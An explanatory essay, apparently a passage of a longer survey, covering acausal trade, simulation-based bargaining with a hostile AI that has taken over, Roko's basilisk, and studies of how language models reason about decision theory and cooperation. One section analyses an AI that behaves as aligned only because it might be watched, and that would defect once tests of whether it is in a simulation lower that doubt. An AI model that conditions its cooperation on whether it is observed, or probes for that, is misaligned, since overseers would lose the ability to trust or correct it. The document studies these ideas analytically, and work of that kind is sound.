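Matolcsi replied that the civilisations offering resources don't have to come from branches that split off recently. Any civilisation roughly like ours would do, including one whose history diverged 200 years ago. A commenter, Ryan, added that small random events decide who is born. If one gifted researcher improves humanity's odds by even one part in ten billion, a single such event affects those odds far more than the figure of 2^−75 suggests.

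Soares accepted that events 50 years ago could matter this much, but he thought a few years was probably too short. Looking further back brings in more survivors, but they would also have many more doomed civilisations to help and less reason to care about any one of them.

#### Finding the right AI

His second objection was that survivors wouldn't know which AI to trade with. One branch's AI might want paperclips and another's giant gold obelisks. If there were 2^100 equally likely kinds of AI, a civilisation that tried to give each kind ten planets would need about 10³¹ planets.

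Matolcsi answers that each surviving civilisation can pick one kind of AI at random and give planets only to that kind. An AI of any given kind then rules 2^−100 of the losing branches and receives planets in 2^−100 of the surviving ones. If surviving and losing branches have equal weight, it gives up 1 × 2^−100 planets on average and gains 10 × 2^−100. The factor of 2^−100 cancels, so the AI still gains ten times what it gives up.

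Soares replied that the survivors' random choices would not match the AIs that really arise. He compared the problem to guessing where the particles are in a gas that was once squeezed into a corner. It's easy to describe a plausible arrangement, but almost none of them would lead back to the corner if time ran backwards. If picking out a real civilisation takes N more bits than the survivors' model of history gives them, only 2^−N of their offer reaches it. An offer of ten planets is then worth 1.25 planets at N = 3 and about 0.6 at N = 4, which is too little to trade for one planet.

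Soares later withdrew this reply, after Matolcsi offered him a bet and they discussed it privately. He accepted that survivors could watch real alien species and wait for one to launch a hostile AI, so they wouldn't have to guess what real AIs are like. He also accepted that a real AI can't tell whether it belongs to the real group or the group the survivors imagined. If the two groups want similar things on the whole, all these AIs control more by accepting the deal than by refusing it, so each should accept.

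The second point seems right for an AI that can't tell the difference. But another commenter thought an ideal reasoner would notice the difference, though a real AI with limited computing power might not.

Soares still had a different reservation. Survivors who find a planet with a hostile AI don't need to hide and test it, because they can offer to buy the people it has kept alive or stored as data. What happens to those people then depends on why the buyers want them, and some buyers would not treat them kindly.

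### Simulators that want opposite things

A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. Suppose humans win in 1% of worlds and run 1,000 simulations in each, while AIs win in the other 99% and run none. An AI that has just taken over should then be about 91% confident that it is in a human simulation. If the AIs instead run 100 simulations in each world they win, that confidence falls to about 9%.

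These extra simulations don't cancel the human offer by themselves. If humans offer ten planets for mercy, a 9% chance of being in a human simulation is worth about 0.9 planets. The chance of being real is now below 1%, so the AI expects to lose less than 0.01 planets by showing mercy. To change its mind, its victorious counterparts would have to reward simulated AIs for refusing, with about one planet each. They would give up 100 planets in each world to save one. Matolcsi makes the general point that running simulations takes few resources while outbidding humanity takes many, and that an AI that cares how many planets it gets would lose by trying.

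Simulators that want people gone for other reasons are a more serious threat to the scheme. If the AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to simulators that give it ten planets for sparing people and another 0.3 to simulators that give it ten for removing them, sparing them is worth 3 − 3 − 0.4, or −0.4 planets. The opposing offers cancel, so the AI does what it would have done without them.

Some offers are compatible. If one simulator wants people left alone and another wants nobody to break rocks, an AI that leaves the planet untouched may earn both rewards.

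Matolcsi lists the number of possible simulators as one way his plan could fail. He thinks this failure is unlikely, because successful descendants of a human-like species have an obvious reason to simulate a world like Earth. But they may simulate it for reasons other than rewarding mercy, and it is hard to see how a young AI could estimate what every other simulator wants.

The number of simulations matters only to some AIs. An AI that follows UDT would compare the total rewards across all worlds, so one simulation that offers ten million planets gives it the same incentive as a million that offer ten each. Matolcsi prefers to run many simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason so consistently, and may respond more to a high probability of being in a simulation.

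### Whether doubt alone would keep an AI aligned

A more ambitious claim, made on an effective altruism forum, is that any civilisation able to build a superintelligence would first test it in many simulations, so the superintelligence should think it is probably in one. If it seeks power in a simulation, the testers will shut it down. If it cooperates, it survives the test or, outside a simulation, coexists peacefully with humans. Cooperation is supposed to be better in both cases, so the superintelligence would behave as if aligned whatever it wanted.

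If cooperation is better for the AI both inside and outside a simulation, the AI would cooperate even if it knew it was not in one. Doubt about being simulated makes a difference only if seizing power would be better for the AI in the real world, and its choice then depends on the probability s that it is in a simulation. Suppose termination is worth 0 to the AI, peaceful coexistence 1, and a successful takeover 100. Seizing power has an expected value of (1 − s) × 100, so the AI cooperates only if s is above 0.99.

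The claim also covers groups of AIs. If one AI suggests a joint rebellion, the others may suspect that testers control it. Testers can control a member only if the group is in a simulation, so the probability that any member is a plant can't exceed s, the probability of being in a simulation, however large the group is. The suspicion therefore can't approach certainty as the group grows, as the claim supposes, unless s is itself close to 1. If s is 0.5, the probability that a group of a thousand AIs contains a plant is at most 0.5.

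An AI that cooperates for these reasons is serving whoever might be watching, a point conceded in the claim's description of the result as survival rather than moral alignment. The AI also has a strong incentive to find out whether anyone is watching. With the payoffs above, an AI that is initially 99.5% sure it is in a simulation will cooperate, but it will stop once new evidence brings that figure below 99%.

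## Roko's basilisk and other threats from a distance

The distant agents in earlier sections mostly offer something in return for help, but they could instead threaten to harm anyone who doesn't help them. *Acausal extortion* is a threat that is never sent and is meant to work only because the victim predicts it. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. The basilisk gives readers no good reason to act or worry, because nobody can predict such an AI well enough to give it a motive for punishing them, and it gains nothing by threatening people who ignore threats.

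### The post and the ban

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko wrote about a well-meaning superintelligent AI that pursued humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a goal that would follow human values while leaving room for moral progress. In the central passage, quoted in the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Roko's basilisk*, Roko suggested that the AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more, making a good outcome more likely.

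Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. Many later accounts reversed his point, presenting the argument as a way to frighten people into funding AI research. The basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the argument got its name because merely hearing it supposedly put a person at risk.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban made the argument famous. Most commenters had rejected the argument, but they could no longer explain why on the site, and outsiders took the ban as a sign that the commenters believed it.

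Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He was shocked that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself believed would get people tortured. He also feared that some variant might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. He called his outburst foolish, and wrote in 2014 that "so far as I know, Roko's Basilisk does not work". LessWrong has since lifted the ban.

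### The five premises

The argument uses the same reasoning that lets two programs cooperate. In the Alignment Forum entry's illustration, Alice lives before Bob and has read the program that Bob will run. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to leave the money, even though he has never sent her a message. Applying this reasoning to a person today and a future AI requires five premises.

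#### Such an AI will exist

Many kinds of AI are possible, and Roko's argument depends on one that punishes people for not helping. Another AI might punish people who helped its rival, and most might punish nobody. Suppose a woman assigns probability *a* to an AI that will punish her for not helping and *b* to one that will punish her equally for helping. Helping lowers her risk only if *a* is greater than *b*. She has no good evidence about either number, but helping would certainly cost her money.

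The people who build AI also have some choice about what they build. If they all expected each other to build a punishing AI, they might be tempted to join in to protect themselves. But they would first have to settle on an AI that almost nobody wants, out of all those they could build.

#### It would want to have been built sooner

A benevolent AI might regret every day its creation was delayed, because it could have saved lives that day. Yudkowsky answers that torture and blackmail violate common human values, so an AI that followed those values would not use them.

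An AI with other goals might not have this scruple. If it wanted as much of the universe as possible, it would value even a short head start. This premise is therefore plausible for some AIs, but not for the one Roko described.

#### The threat would have moved people to help

Suppose the AI gains 100 units from each person who helps because of the threat and loses 1 unit punishing each person who refuses. If a fraction *f* of people give in, the AI's average net gain is 100*f* − (1 − *f*) units per person. This is positive when *f* is above 1/101, or about 1%, so the threat can benefit the AI even if few people give in.

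But *f* depends on how people respond to the threat. If they all ignore it, *f* is zero, and the AI loses a unit for each person it punishes. An AI that foresees this has no reason to make the threat. In his angry reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that the obvious solution was to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail.

The threat might also backfire. One commenter told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates rather than donations, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

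#### Punishing people is still worthwhile afterwards

Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it exist any sooner, so an AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would regard punishment as a waste of resources. Many commenters raised this objection, and it refutes the argument as applied to CDT agents.

The objection that an agent gains nothing by carrying out a threat after the fact doesn't settle the matter for every agent. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) pays the driver even after reaching safety. Roko relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. An agent that keeps promises because of such reasoning might carry out threats for the same reason. Yudkowsky accepts that most arguments against defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma also count against this objection.

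He also argues that an AI does best if people believe its threat and help it, and it then punishes nobody, because punishment uses resources. People can't rule out such a bluff the way Alice can with Bob, because she has read Bob's program and nobody has read the program of a future superintelligence.

#### People can predict the AI well enough

The AI benefits from punishing people only if more of them would help an AI that punishes than one that bluffs. Suppose 1,000 people have heard the argument, and ten of them help out of fear. They can't tell whether the AI would carry out its threat, so the same ten would help if it were bluffing. Punishing the other 990 uses 990 units of resources and gains the AI nothing. If each helper contributes 100 units, punishment is worthwhile only if it brings in at least ten more helpers than a bluff would.

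Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could provide this link even on purpose. He wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon similarly argues that to make a specific, conditional deal with an AI, a person would have to simulate it in great detail, not just vaguely imagine it. Raemon would want the computing power of at least a planet-sized brain before trying.

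One reader asked why the AI couldn't punish people to slightly increase the chance that they would help. If each helper were worth a billion units, punishing the 990 would be worthwhile even if it raised the expected number of helpers by only about a millionth of a person. But the increase has to come from people's ability to predict what this AI would really do. A person who has read a forum post about a hypothetical AI imagines the same thing whether or not a real one would later punish her. As with evidential cooperation, large stakes can compensate for a weak link between the AI's choice and hers, but they make no difference if there is no link.

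It is hard to prove that the link is exactly zero, but a faint link could just as well make people less likely to help. Ignoring threats also remains a good response however strong the link is. Raemon adds that if a dangerous exception did exist, thinking about it in more detail would presumably do harm, so worrying would not help then either.

### Attempts to revive the argument

Later versions usually try to make the punisher easier to predict, or to do without prediction. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* leaves out blackmail and raises the possibility that readers are already in a simulation. The people in this simulation are asking whether they should help create more such simulations, and anyone who answers no will suffer.

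The argument rests on comparing two hypotheses. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever thinks about this question if the world is as it appears, but nearly everyone does if people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations. Anyone who thinks about it therefore has evidence that favours the simulation hypothesis by a factor of about 10,000.

Someone who had given the simulations a one-in-a-billion chance should raise it by a factor of 10,000, to only about one in 100,000. The author also concedes that this reasoning would favour any hypothesis on which most observers have exactly one's own thoughts, and may imply that nobody else exists. In a later comment, the author doubts the method itself. Each hypothesis contains exactly one observer the person would identify as herself, so on another view of such evidence, her thoughts favour neither.

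Commenters raised several other objections:

- A person always has to ask what she would divert from her own goals, and a demand this speculative doesn't justify diverting anything.
- An agent that believed in such threats would worry about its own possible simulators. It would try to please them before spending anything on people who were long dead, unless it feared that they would punish it for failing to punish others.
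- The argument has the same flaw as Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because an eternal reward outweighs any earthly loss. It is easy to imagine many gods with different demands, and there is no way to know which one to obey.

One commenter proposed threatening the punisher in return, by committing to create AIs that would simulate its situation and punish it if it tortured anyone. The original author replied that this would mean creating intelligent beings to punish them, which was what people objected to in the basilisk.

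The author's own version also depends on people giving in. The simulations exist only if enough people answer yes and then carry out an enormous project. A person who answers no doesn't add to the simulations.

#### A punisher that is easier to imagine

*Is acausal extortion possible?* replaces the superintelligence with an alien who controls one. The alien lives in another branch of the quantum multiverse and has its AI simulate people in other branches. If it sees someone thinking about this possibility, it will torture copies of her unless she does what it wants. She can't tell whether she is a copy, so she has a reason to obey. The author thinks people can model an alien more easily than a superintelligence, which would remove the main obstacle Yudkowsky identified.

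One commenter replied that people know nothing about aliens and struggle to predict even other humans. Another asked how it could be blackmail if the victim didn't know what the blackmailer wanted. The author answered that the demand could be anything, such as ordering chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, because of some remote chain of consequences. A different alien might want the victim to order vanilla, and she would then be punished whatever she ordered. The author concluded that merely understanding the idea was dangerous.

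That conclusion leaves out the aliens' reason for punishing anyone. The alien that wants chocolate punishes people only to make them order chocolate. If the threats cancel out and she orders whatever she likes, neither alien has influenced her, so neither has a reason to use resources on punishing her. An alien that would torture her whatever she did is not extorting her, and it would torture her even if she had never heard of the idea.

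The threats might not cancel exactly, since some aliens may be more common than others, but she would need to know which ones. Another commenter pointed out that some aliens might reward people for refusing, and that nobody knows the proportions. Calling every possibility equally likely is also a guess, so the commenter recommended not acting on possibilities that people know nothing about.

#### A cheaper punishment

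Another version drops Roko's assumption that the AI is benevolent and allows it any goal. To save resources, the AI carries out its threat in only a small, random fraction of the worlds where it exists. This does not make the AI easier to predict, because someone who can't tell whether it would always punish also can't tell whether it would sometimes punish.

This version's author also raises the objection that other superintelligences, if they care about evolved beings, might take resources from an AI that tortures such beings. If an AI expected to lose even a millionth of its territory this way, the threat would be worth making only if the AI gained more than that from it.

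### Threats between advanced agents

In a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Wei Dai agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. He is still quite worried about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values, because the argument about human limitations will no longer apply. He thinks understanding the problem requires solving philosophical questions that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help, so he wants AIs whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other abilities.

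His worry is reasonable, because the most convincing answer to Roko depends on people's limited ability to predict. Two advanced AIs might prove things about each other's behaviour, as FairBot does, and so rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs might cooperate if they knew enough about each other, but asks why a victim would work to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. An agent that models others to trade with them might also learn about their threats.

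Advanced agents would then have to rely on refusing. Suppose an agent loses 10 units each time it gives in to a threat and 100 each time someone carries out a threat against it. Always refusing is therefore better than always giving in only if it makes threats less than a tenth as common.

An extorter gains nothing by threatening an agent it predicts will refuse, so an agent that refuses is safer if others can predict it accurately. But an extorter may still punish the agent after predicting its response badly or committing to a threat before considering who will refuse, as in a commitment race.

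Yudkowsky would answer such commitments with a version of the Fair Policy, giving in just rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by making the demand. If someone demands $6 of a shared $10 and will otherwise leave both sides with nothing, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then expects slightly less than $5, the amount he considers fair. By the same reasoning, people facing the AI that gains 100 units from a helper and loses 1 on each punishment would give in less than once in 101 times.

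He is harsher toward what he calls *utility function inverters*, agents that threaten to do the opposite of whatever their victims want. He suggests destroying them, but not making the same kind of threat against them, because nobody should want a world full of such threats.

An agent that refuses threats but accepts trades also has to tell them apart. Suppose Stapley says it will make no paperclips unless Clippy makes staples. If Stapley would otherwise have made none, this is an offer to trade. If it would have made ten anyway and stops only to pressure Clippy, it is a threat. The difference depends on what Stapley would have done if it had no hope of influencing Clippy, which a distant agent may find hard to work out. According to the Alignment Forum entry, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, or shown whether theories such as UDT ever give in to blackmail.

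### Which goals are open to extortion

In Armstrong's series on acausal trade, an agent is open to extortion only if its utility function has a *negative side*, meaning that somebody with no causal contact with the agent can lower the function's value. Any agent, however, can end up with a bad deal.

Suppose an agent wants as many staples as possible to exist, and others can't reach the staples it has. A distant agent can make more staples or make none, so the worst it can do is refuse to help. But a distant agent can make things worse for an agent that wants as little suffering as possible, by creating suffering in its own part of the world. It can do the same to the agent from an earlier example that cares about average happiness.

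Opposed goals are an extreme case. Armstrong calls two utility functions opposed if each agent would rather the other pursue nothing than pursue any mixture of their goals. For example, an agent that wants more green objects and one that wants fewer are opposed. The best that others can offer such an agent may be to stop pursuing the goal it dislikes.

Roko's threat meets Armstrong's condition only if the victim cares about something the AI can harm. If the AI arises after her death, it can punish only a copy of her. The threat then gives her a reason to obey if she cares what happens to copies or suspects that she is one.

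An agent could try to protect itself by no longer caring about the outcomes it wants to avoid. For example, if it stopped caring about suffering in places it can't reach, nobody there could use suffering to threaten it. Other agents' expected behaviour would have caused this change of goals, but the change would not be adoption, because the agent would not take on the extorter's goals. The agent could also no longer trade for less suffering elsewhere. A policy of refusing threats protects it without this loss, if others can predict the policy.

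### Threats compared with rewards

The basilisk and competition for a counterparty's favour both depend on a distant agent that responds to what it predicts. They create different incentives:

| | Acausal extortion | Competition for favour |
|---|---|---|
| What the counterparty would do | Harm agents that refuse | Help the agents it prefers |
| When it has to spend resources | When the threat fails | When the offer succeeds |
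| What it wants from an agent | Usually a service | A service, or adoption if it rewards only converts |
| Effect of many counterparties | Opposed threats may cancel | Agents can serve goals that several share |
| Effect of refusing | Weakens the reason to threaten | Leaves the reward to a rival |

The last difference matters most for pressure on goals. If one of ten rivals refuses to compete for a reward, the counterparty can reward one of the other nine, so refusing does little to discourage such offers. But refusing a threat makes threats less profitable, which helps other possible victims, and giving in encourages more threats. Agents that think alike have an especially strong reason to refuse, because each can expect the others to refuse too.

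An extorter never has to punish anybody if everyone gives in, whereas an agent whose offer is accepted has to deliver what it promised. Extortion could therefore take very few resources among agents that are known to yield.

Roko's AI asks for money or work and doesn't need its victims to share its goals. An extorter could instead demand that its victims adopt its goals, as the stronger agent in Miller and colleagues' story did when it threatened war. But this demand faces the same obstacles as any other acausal threat, and the extorter would also have to tell converts from pretenders.

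Roko's basilisk doesn't select among the goals of people alive today. Punishing a copy of someone in the future doesn't remove anyone from the present population or give those who obeyed more successors.

### Predictions that bring themselves about

An idea about the future can also influence the present without any threat or bargain. The philosopher Nick Land coined the word *hyperstition* in 1995 for an idea that makes itself real by spreading, and some writers have applied it to the basilisk. If investors expect an asset to rise, for example, they buy it and push up its price. An essay on an effective altruism forum uses Land's work to describe "Pythia", a possible future AI that wants nothing except more power. People who foresee powerful AI may race to build it, and agents that put everything into gaining power may outcompete those that also pursue other goals. Selection would then make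 power-seeking more common. Pythia does not have to predict anyone, reward helpers or punish those who refuse, because it would arise through people acting on their expectations and some agents gaining more resources than others. A policy of refusing blackmail would therefore not stop it. The essay does not present Pythia as inevitable, and suggests that a powerful system with better goals might last if it kept checking itself for changes in its values.

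## Whether the pressure can be observed

To show that seeking a distant counterparty's favour changes an agent's goals, an observer would need a case with these features:

- No message, payment or observation passes between the agent and the counterparty.
- The agent predicts that the counterparty would favour agents that share its goals.
- The agent's goals change because of that prediction, and they stay changed.

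The last feature is hard to check, because adoption and service can look identical from outside. If Clippy starts making staples, it may have come to value staples, or it may only want the paperclips it expects Stapley to make in return. One test would be to convince Clippy that Stapley does not exist and see whether it keeps making staples. It normally would only if it had come to value them. But the test could mislead, because an updateless Clippy that still valued only paperclips might keep to a policy it had chosen before it heard the news. The observer would also have to watch similar AIs that had never thought about Stapley, to see whether they drifted towards staples too.

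Nobody seems to have reported a case of this pressure. The available experiments test single steps of the argument, mostly whether people and AI systems treat their own choices as evidence about someone else's.

### Why one side cannot confirm a trade

An agent in an acausal trade cannot detect its counterparty's help, because any detectable trace would put the two in causal contact. The agent's own behaviour is not evidence that the counterparty exists either, because it depends on the agent's estimate of the counterparty, not on the counterparty itself. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Stapley exists, and then sees Clippy making staples for it. Clippy would have made them whether or not Stapley existed, so the chance is still 10%.

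Even if we saw Clippy and Stapley help each other, we could not see what Stapley would have done if Clippy had refused. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's view that this makes the rival decision theories impossible to falsify, since they differ only on what would follow from acts an agent doesn't perform. Experiments can still measure how often two agents' choices match and which kinds of agent end up with more.

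### People who don't know the other's choice

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published a study in which people played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In some rounds, players learned the other person's choice before making their own. Oesterheld quotes the results from a 2011 paper by Pothos and colleagues.

| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player defected | 3% |
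| The other player cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

The last figure is surprising because the other player must have either cooperated or defected. If people who didn't know the other player's choice had guessed it, and then acted as they would have on learning that their guess was right, between 3% and 16% of them would have cooperated.

An EDT agent could produce this pattern, because learning the other player's choice removes its reason to cooperate, just as the postal worker's forecast did. Oesterheld adds that altruism and concern for reputation explain the pattern poorly, since both should make people repay cooperation they know about. The usual explanation is that the players were irrational.

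*Translucent Players* (2016) gives a causal explanation of the same pattern. If a player suspects that the other can partly detect her intentions and would respond if she meant to defect, she has an ordinary reason to cooperate. That reason disappears once she knows the other's choice. The paper also connects its model to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their thoughts influenced others although they know that they don't. The three percentages are consistent with both evidential reasoning and a fear of being detected.

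In 1984, Quattrone and Tversky asked students to imagine supporting a party in an election. Some read that turnout among the party's own supporters would decide the result, and others that uncommitted voters would. One vote has the same effect in both cases, but students in the first group were more willing to vote. They also thought their party was more likely to win if they voted. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who suspected that people vote partly because they think "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?" But the students only had to say what they would do, which took no effort.

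A 2009 study by Fischer, which Oesterheld also cites, found that people who cooperated in a one-shot dilemma tended to expect the other player to cooperate too. This is consistent with superrational reasoning, but also with people deciding to cooperate for some other reason and then assuming that others are like them.

The reasons people give are less encouraging for superrationality. Six of Hofstadter's twenty friends cooperated, but not because they had followed his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Scott Buresh did assume that everyone else had reasoned as he had. He had felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he estimated that a third of the players would cooperate.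 He defected because that paid much better against such a group. He used his similarity to the others to forecast their choices, then treated the forecast as fixed when making his own.

Oesterheld concludes that people do not have strong acausal intuitions in everyday life. If he is right, those who take acausal reasoning seriously can count on fewer partners, because their decisions are poorly correlated with everyone else's. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more professional philosophers favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes than taking one, but neither answer won a majority.

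### Programs that read each other

Program games test whether agents that can inspect one another will cooperate, and they have produced results in working code as well as in proofs. Cooperation is far from automatic. For example, a deceptive entry won the early tournament that Oesterheld described.

Language models can now write the entries. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs for games in which each program can read the other. They tested how well the models predicted a program's behaviour, and let them revise their programs over repeated games, both in pairs and in populations where successful strategies spread. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

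Results from games in which programs receive their opponents' code support the idea that agents can base cooperation on one another's reasoning, and that impostors appear when they do. But a distant agent never receives the other's code. Selection in these games also acts on strategies rather than goals, since the designers set the goal for every entry.

### What language models recommend

Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions in 2024 to find out how language models reason about decision theory. Some questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have correct answers. Others ask what the model itself would do. According to Epoch AI, Redwood Research's DTBench benchmark has 407 questions about understanding and 130 about attitudes. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert checked every answer. A model that guessed at random would get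 40% of the questions about understanding right.

The 2024 study found that models that understood the theories better were also more inclined to side with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on pre-release tests, repeated the work on newer models and found the same. Giving a model more computation to think raised both its understanding and its agreement with EDT.

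Mythos 5 often went beyond these two theories. At its highest effort setting, it mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

- In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the option they favoured over CDT's.
- In 12, it concluded that FDT sided with CDT against EDT, and it followed FDT in ten of them.

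The model therefore chose the answer it attributed to FDT in 100 of the 102 cases. This suggests that its agreement with EDT comes partly from questions where EDT and FDT recommend the same answer. However, Anthropic had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends for these questions, so the count depends on the model's own interpretation of the theory.

Some of the questions can also give misleading results. Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's authors, went through the answers in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT. Sixteen of them came from such questions. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a forum discussion of that model, reproduces one about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will train an agent to behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The scoring treats that as the CDT answer, but someone who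 favours EDT could easily give it too.

Excluding those questions, Cooper counted 17 on which Opus 4.7 departed at least partly from EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so the model was not simply following FDT. In one case its answer was equivalent to refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which neither theory recommends on Cooper's reading.

A model's answers may also reflect its training. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a forum post reporting an informal check, found that the major models all chose one box. Its author suggests that people who write about decision theory online may favour that answer, that the human raters who help train models may prefer it, or that the option that pays more may be easier to argue for in words. None of these explanations requires a disposition to bargain with distant agents. A model that recommends one-boxing in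 a quiz may also behave differently when it has something to lose.

### Models that are told how alike they are

A more direct test is to put a model in a dilemma and tell it how similar the other player is. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Each model had to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection earned each 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the player left cooperating got 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions, as a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and that the other player had seen the same information. Each model answered ten times at each percentage.

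With no mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The percentages changed this for most of them.

| Models | Response as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never cooperate at 0%; switch to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100% |
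| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts throughout, and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

The models' written reasoning explains much of this. Many of them treated the percentage as the probability, s, that the other player would choose as they did, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. In a few answers, the models assumed instead that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite. Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s, and cooperating is better only when s is above 0.75. At 60% similarity, the two assumptions lead to opposite choices. Distant agents could therefore estimate their similarity correctly and still disagree about what to do with the estimate.

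The models also responded to the stakes much as this calculation predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, by adding 3 points whenever the other player cooperated, the threshold under the first assumption fell to 20%, and with a payoff of 10 it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation once similarity was somewhere between 10% and 30%. Cooperation was harder in a game with three players. If each of the two other players follows a model's choice with a probability of 50%, both do so only a quarter of the time.

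GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, where a model is in effect playing a copy of itself. It argued that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, that the other player reasons identically, and that both will therefore defect. This is the clearest example of Buresh's mistake, if it is a mistake. In other studies that Kundu and colleagues cite, researchers told models which system they faced. Long and Teplica found in 2025 that naming the opponent as the same model changed how much models contributed in a repeated public goods game. Za, Panos and Cuheln found in 2026 that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two were the same model.

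#### Similarity that means nothing

The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was worth acting on. In one version, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how anyone will play. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make a similar error. In one experiment, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

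The researchers also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and let the pairs play. They first based the scores on how often the models' answers agreed on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The answers rarely agreed, and the models nearly always defected, averaging 1.02 points. The researchers then showed each model the other's answers and explanations and asked it to judge the similarity itself. The models rated themselves much more alike, and the average rose to 1.62. Only the scoring method had changed, so cooperation depended on the score in the prompt, whether or not that score measured anything relevant.

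This matters for bargaining at a distance, where an agent has to estimate the similarity itself and never finds out whether it was right. If it overestimates, as these models did, it will help partners that give nothing back.

The experiment shows that a belief about another agent's reasoning can change what a model does without any messages between them, but it gives no sign that the belief changes the model's goals. A second AI system checked the models' written reasoning for various kinds of justification. It found that they nearly always aimed to maximise their own points, even when they cooperated, and rarely mentioned the total for both players. Their cooperation was a service offered for their own gain. The researchers had also supplied the goal, the opponent and the score, so the experiment could not have shown a model adopting a new goal.

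#### Why cooperation alone proves little

Models cooperate for many reasons, so an overall rate of cooperation is weak evidence about acausal reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a control game in which cooperating is always the best choice for each player. Models that answer without a separate reasoning stage cooperated only about 60% of the time. If they miss the best choice that often when they have no incentive to defect, their cooperation in a real dilemma may not be strategic.

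Reasoning can make models more or less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and in each case the reasoning model cooperated less. Groups of only OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT-4o earned more than groups of only its reasoning model o1, though in mixed groups o1 earned more by taking advantage of the others. Those models had no information about similarity. When Kundu and colleagues supplied it and raised Gemini's reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply from defecting to cooperating near the 50% threshold. More reasoning seems to make models follow more closely the incentives they recognise, and a similarity score gives some of them a new incentive.

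### How ordinary training selects

Training already selects language models strongly for pleasing someone else. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model may end up pursuing whatever its graders reward, much as if it had competed for a counterparty's favour. But the grader reads the model's answers, and the scores directly change the model. The model doesn't have to predict a distant agent or follow any particular decision theory, and a simple program with no concept of other agents would change in the same way.

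Selection by a grader is closer to filtering than to adoption, because tendencies that score well become more common without the model having to choose to change. An experimenter could distinguish this from acausal pressure by having the grader give every answer the same score, which would remove the grader's influence. If the model still came to share a distant agent's goals, there would have to be another explanation, and the first place to look would be its training text.

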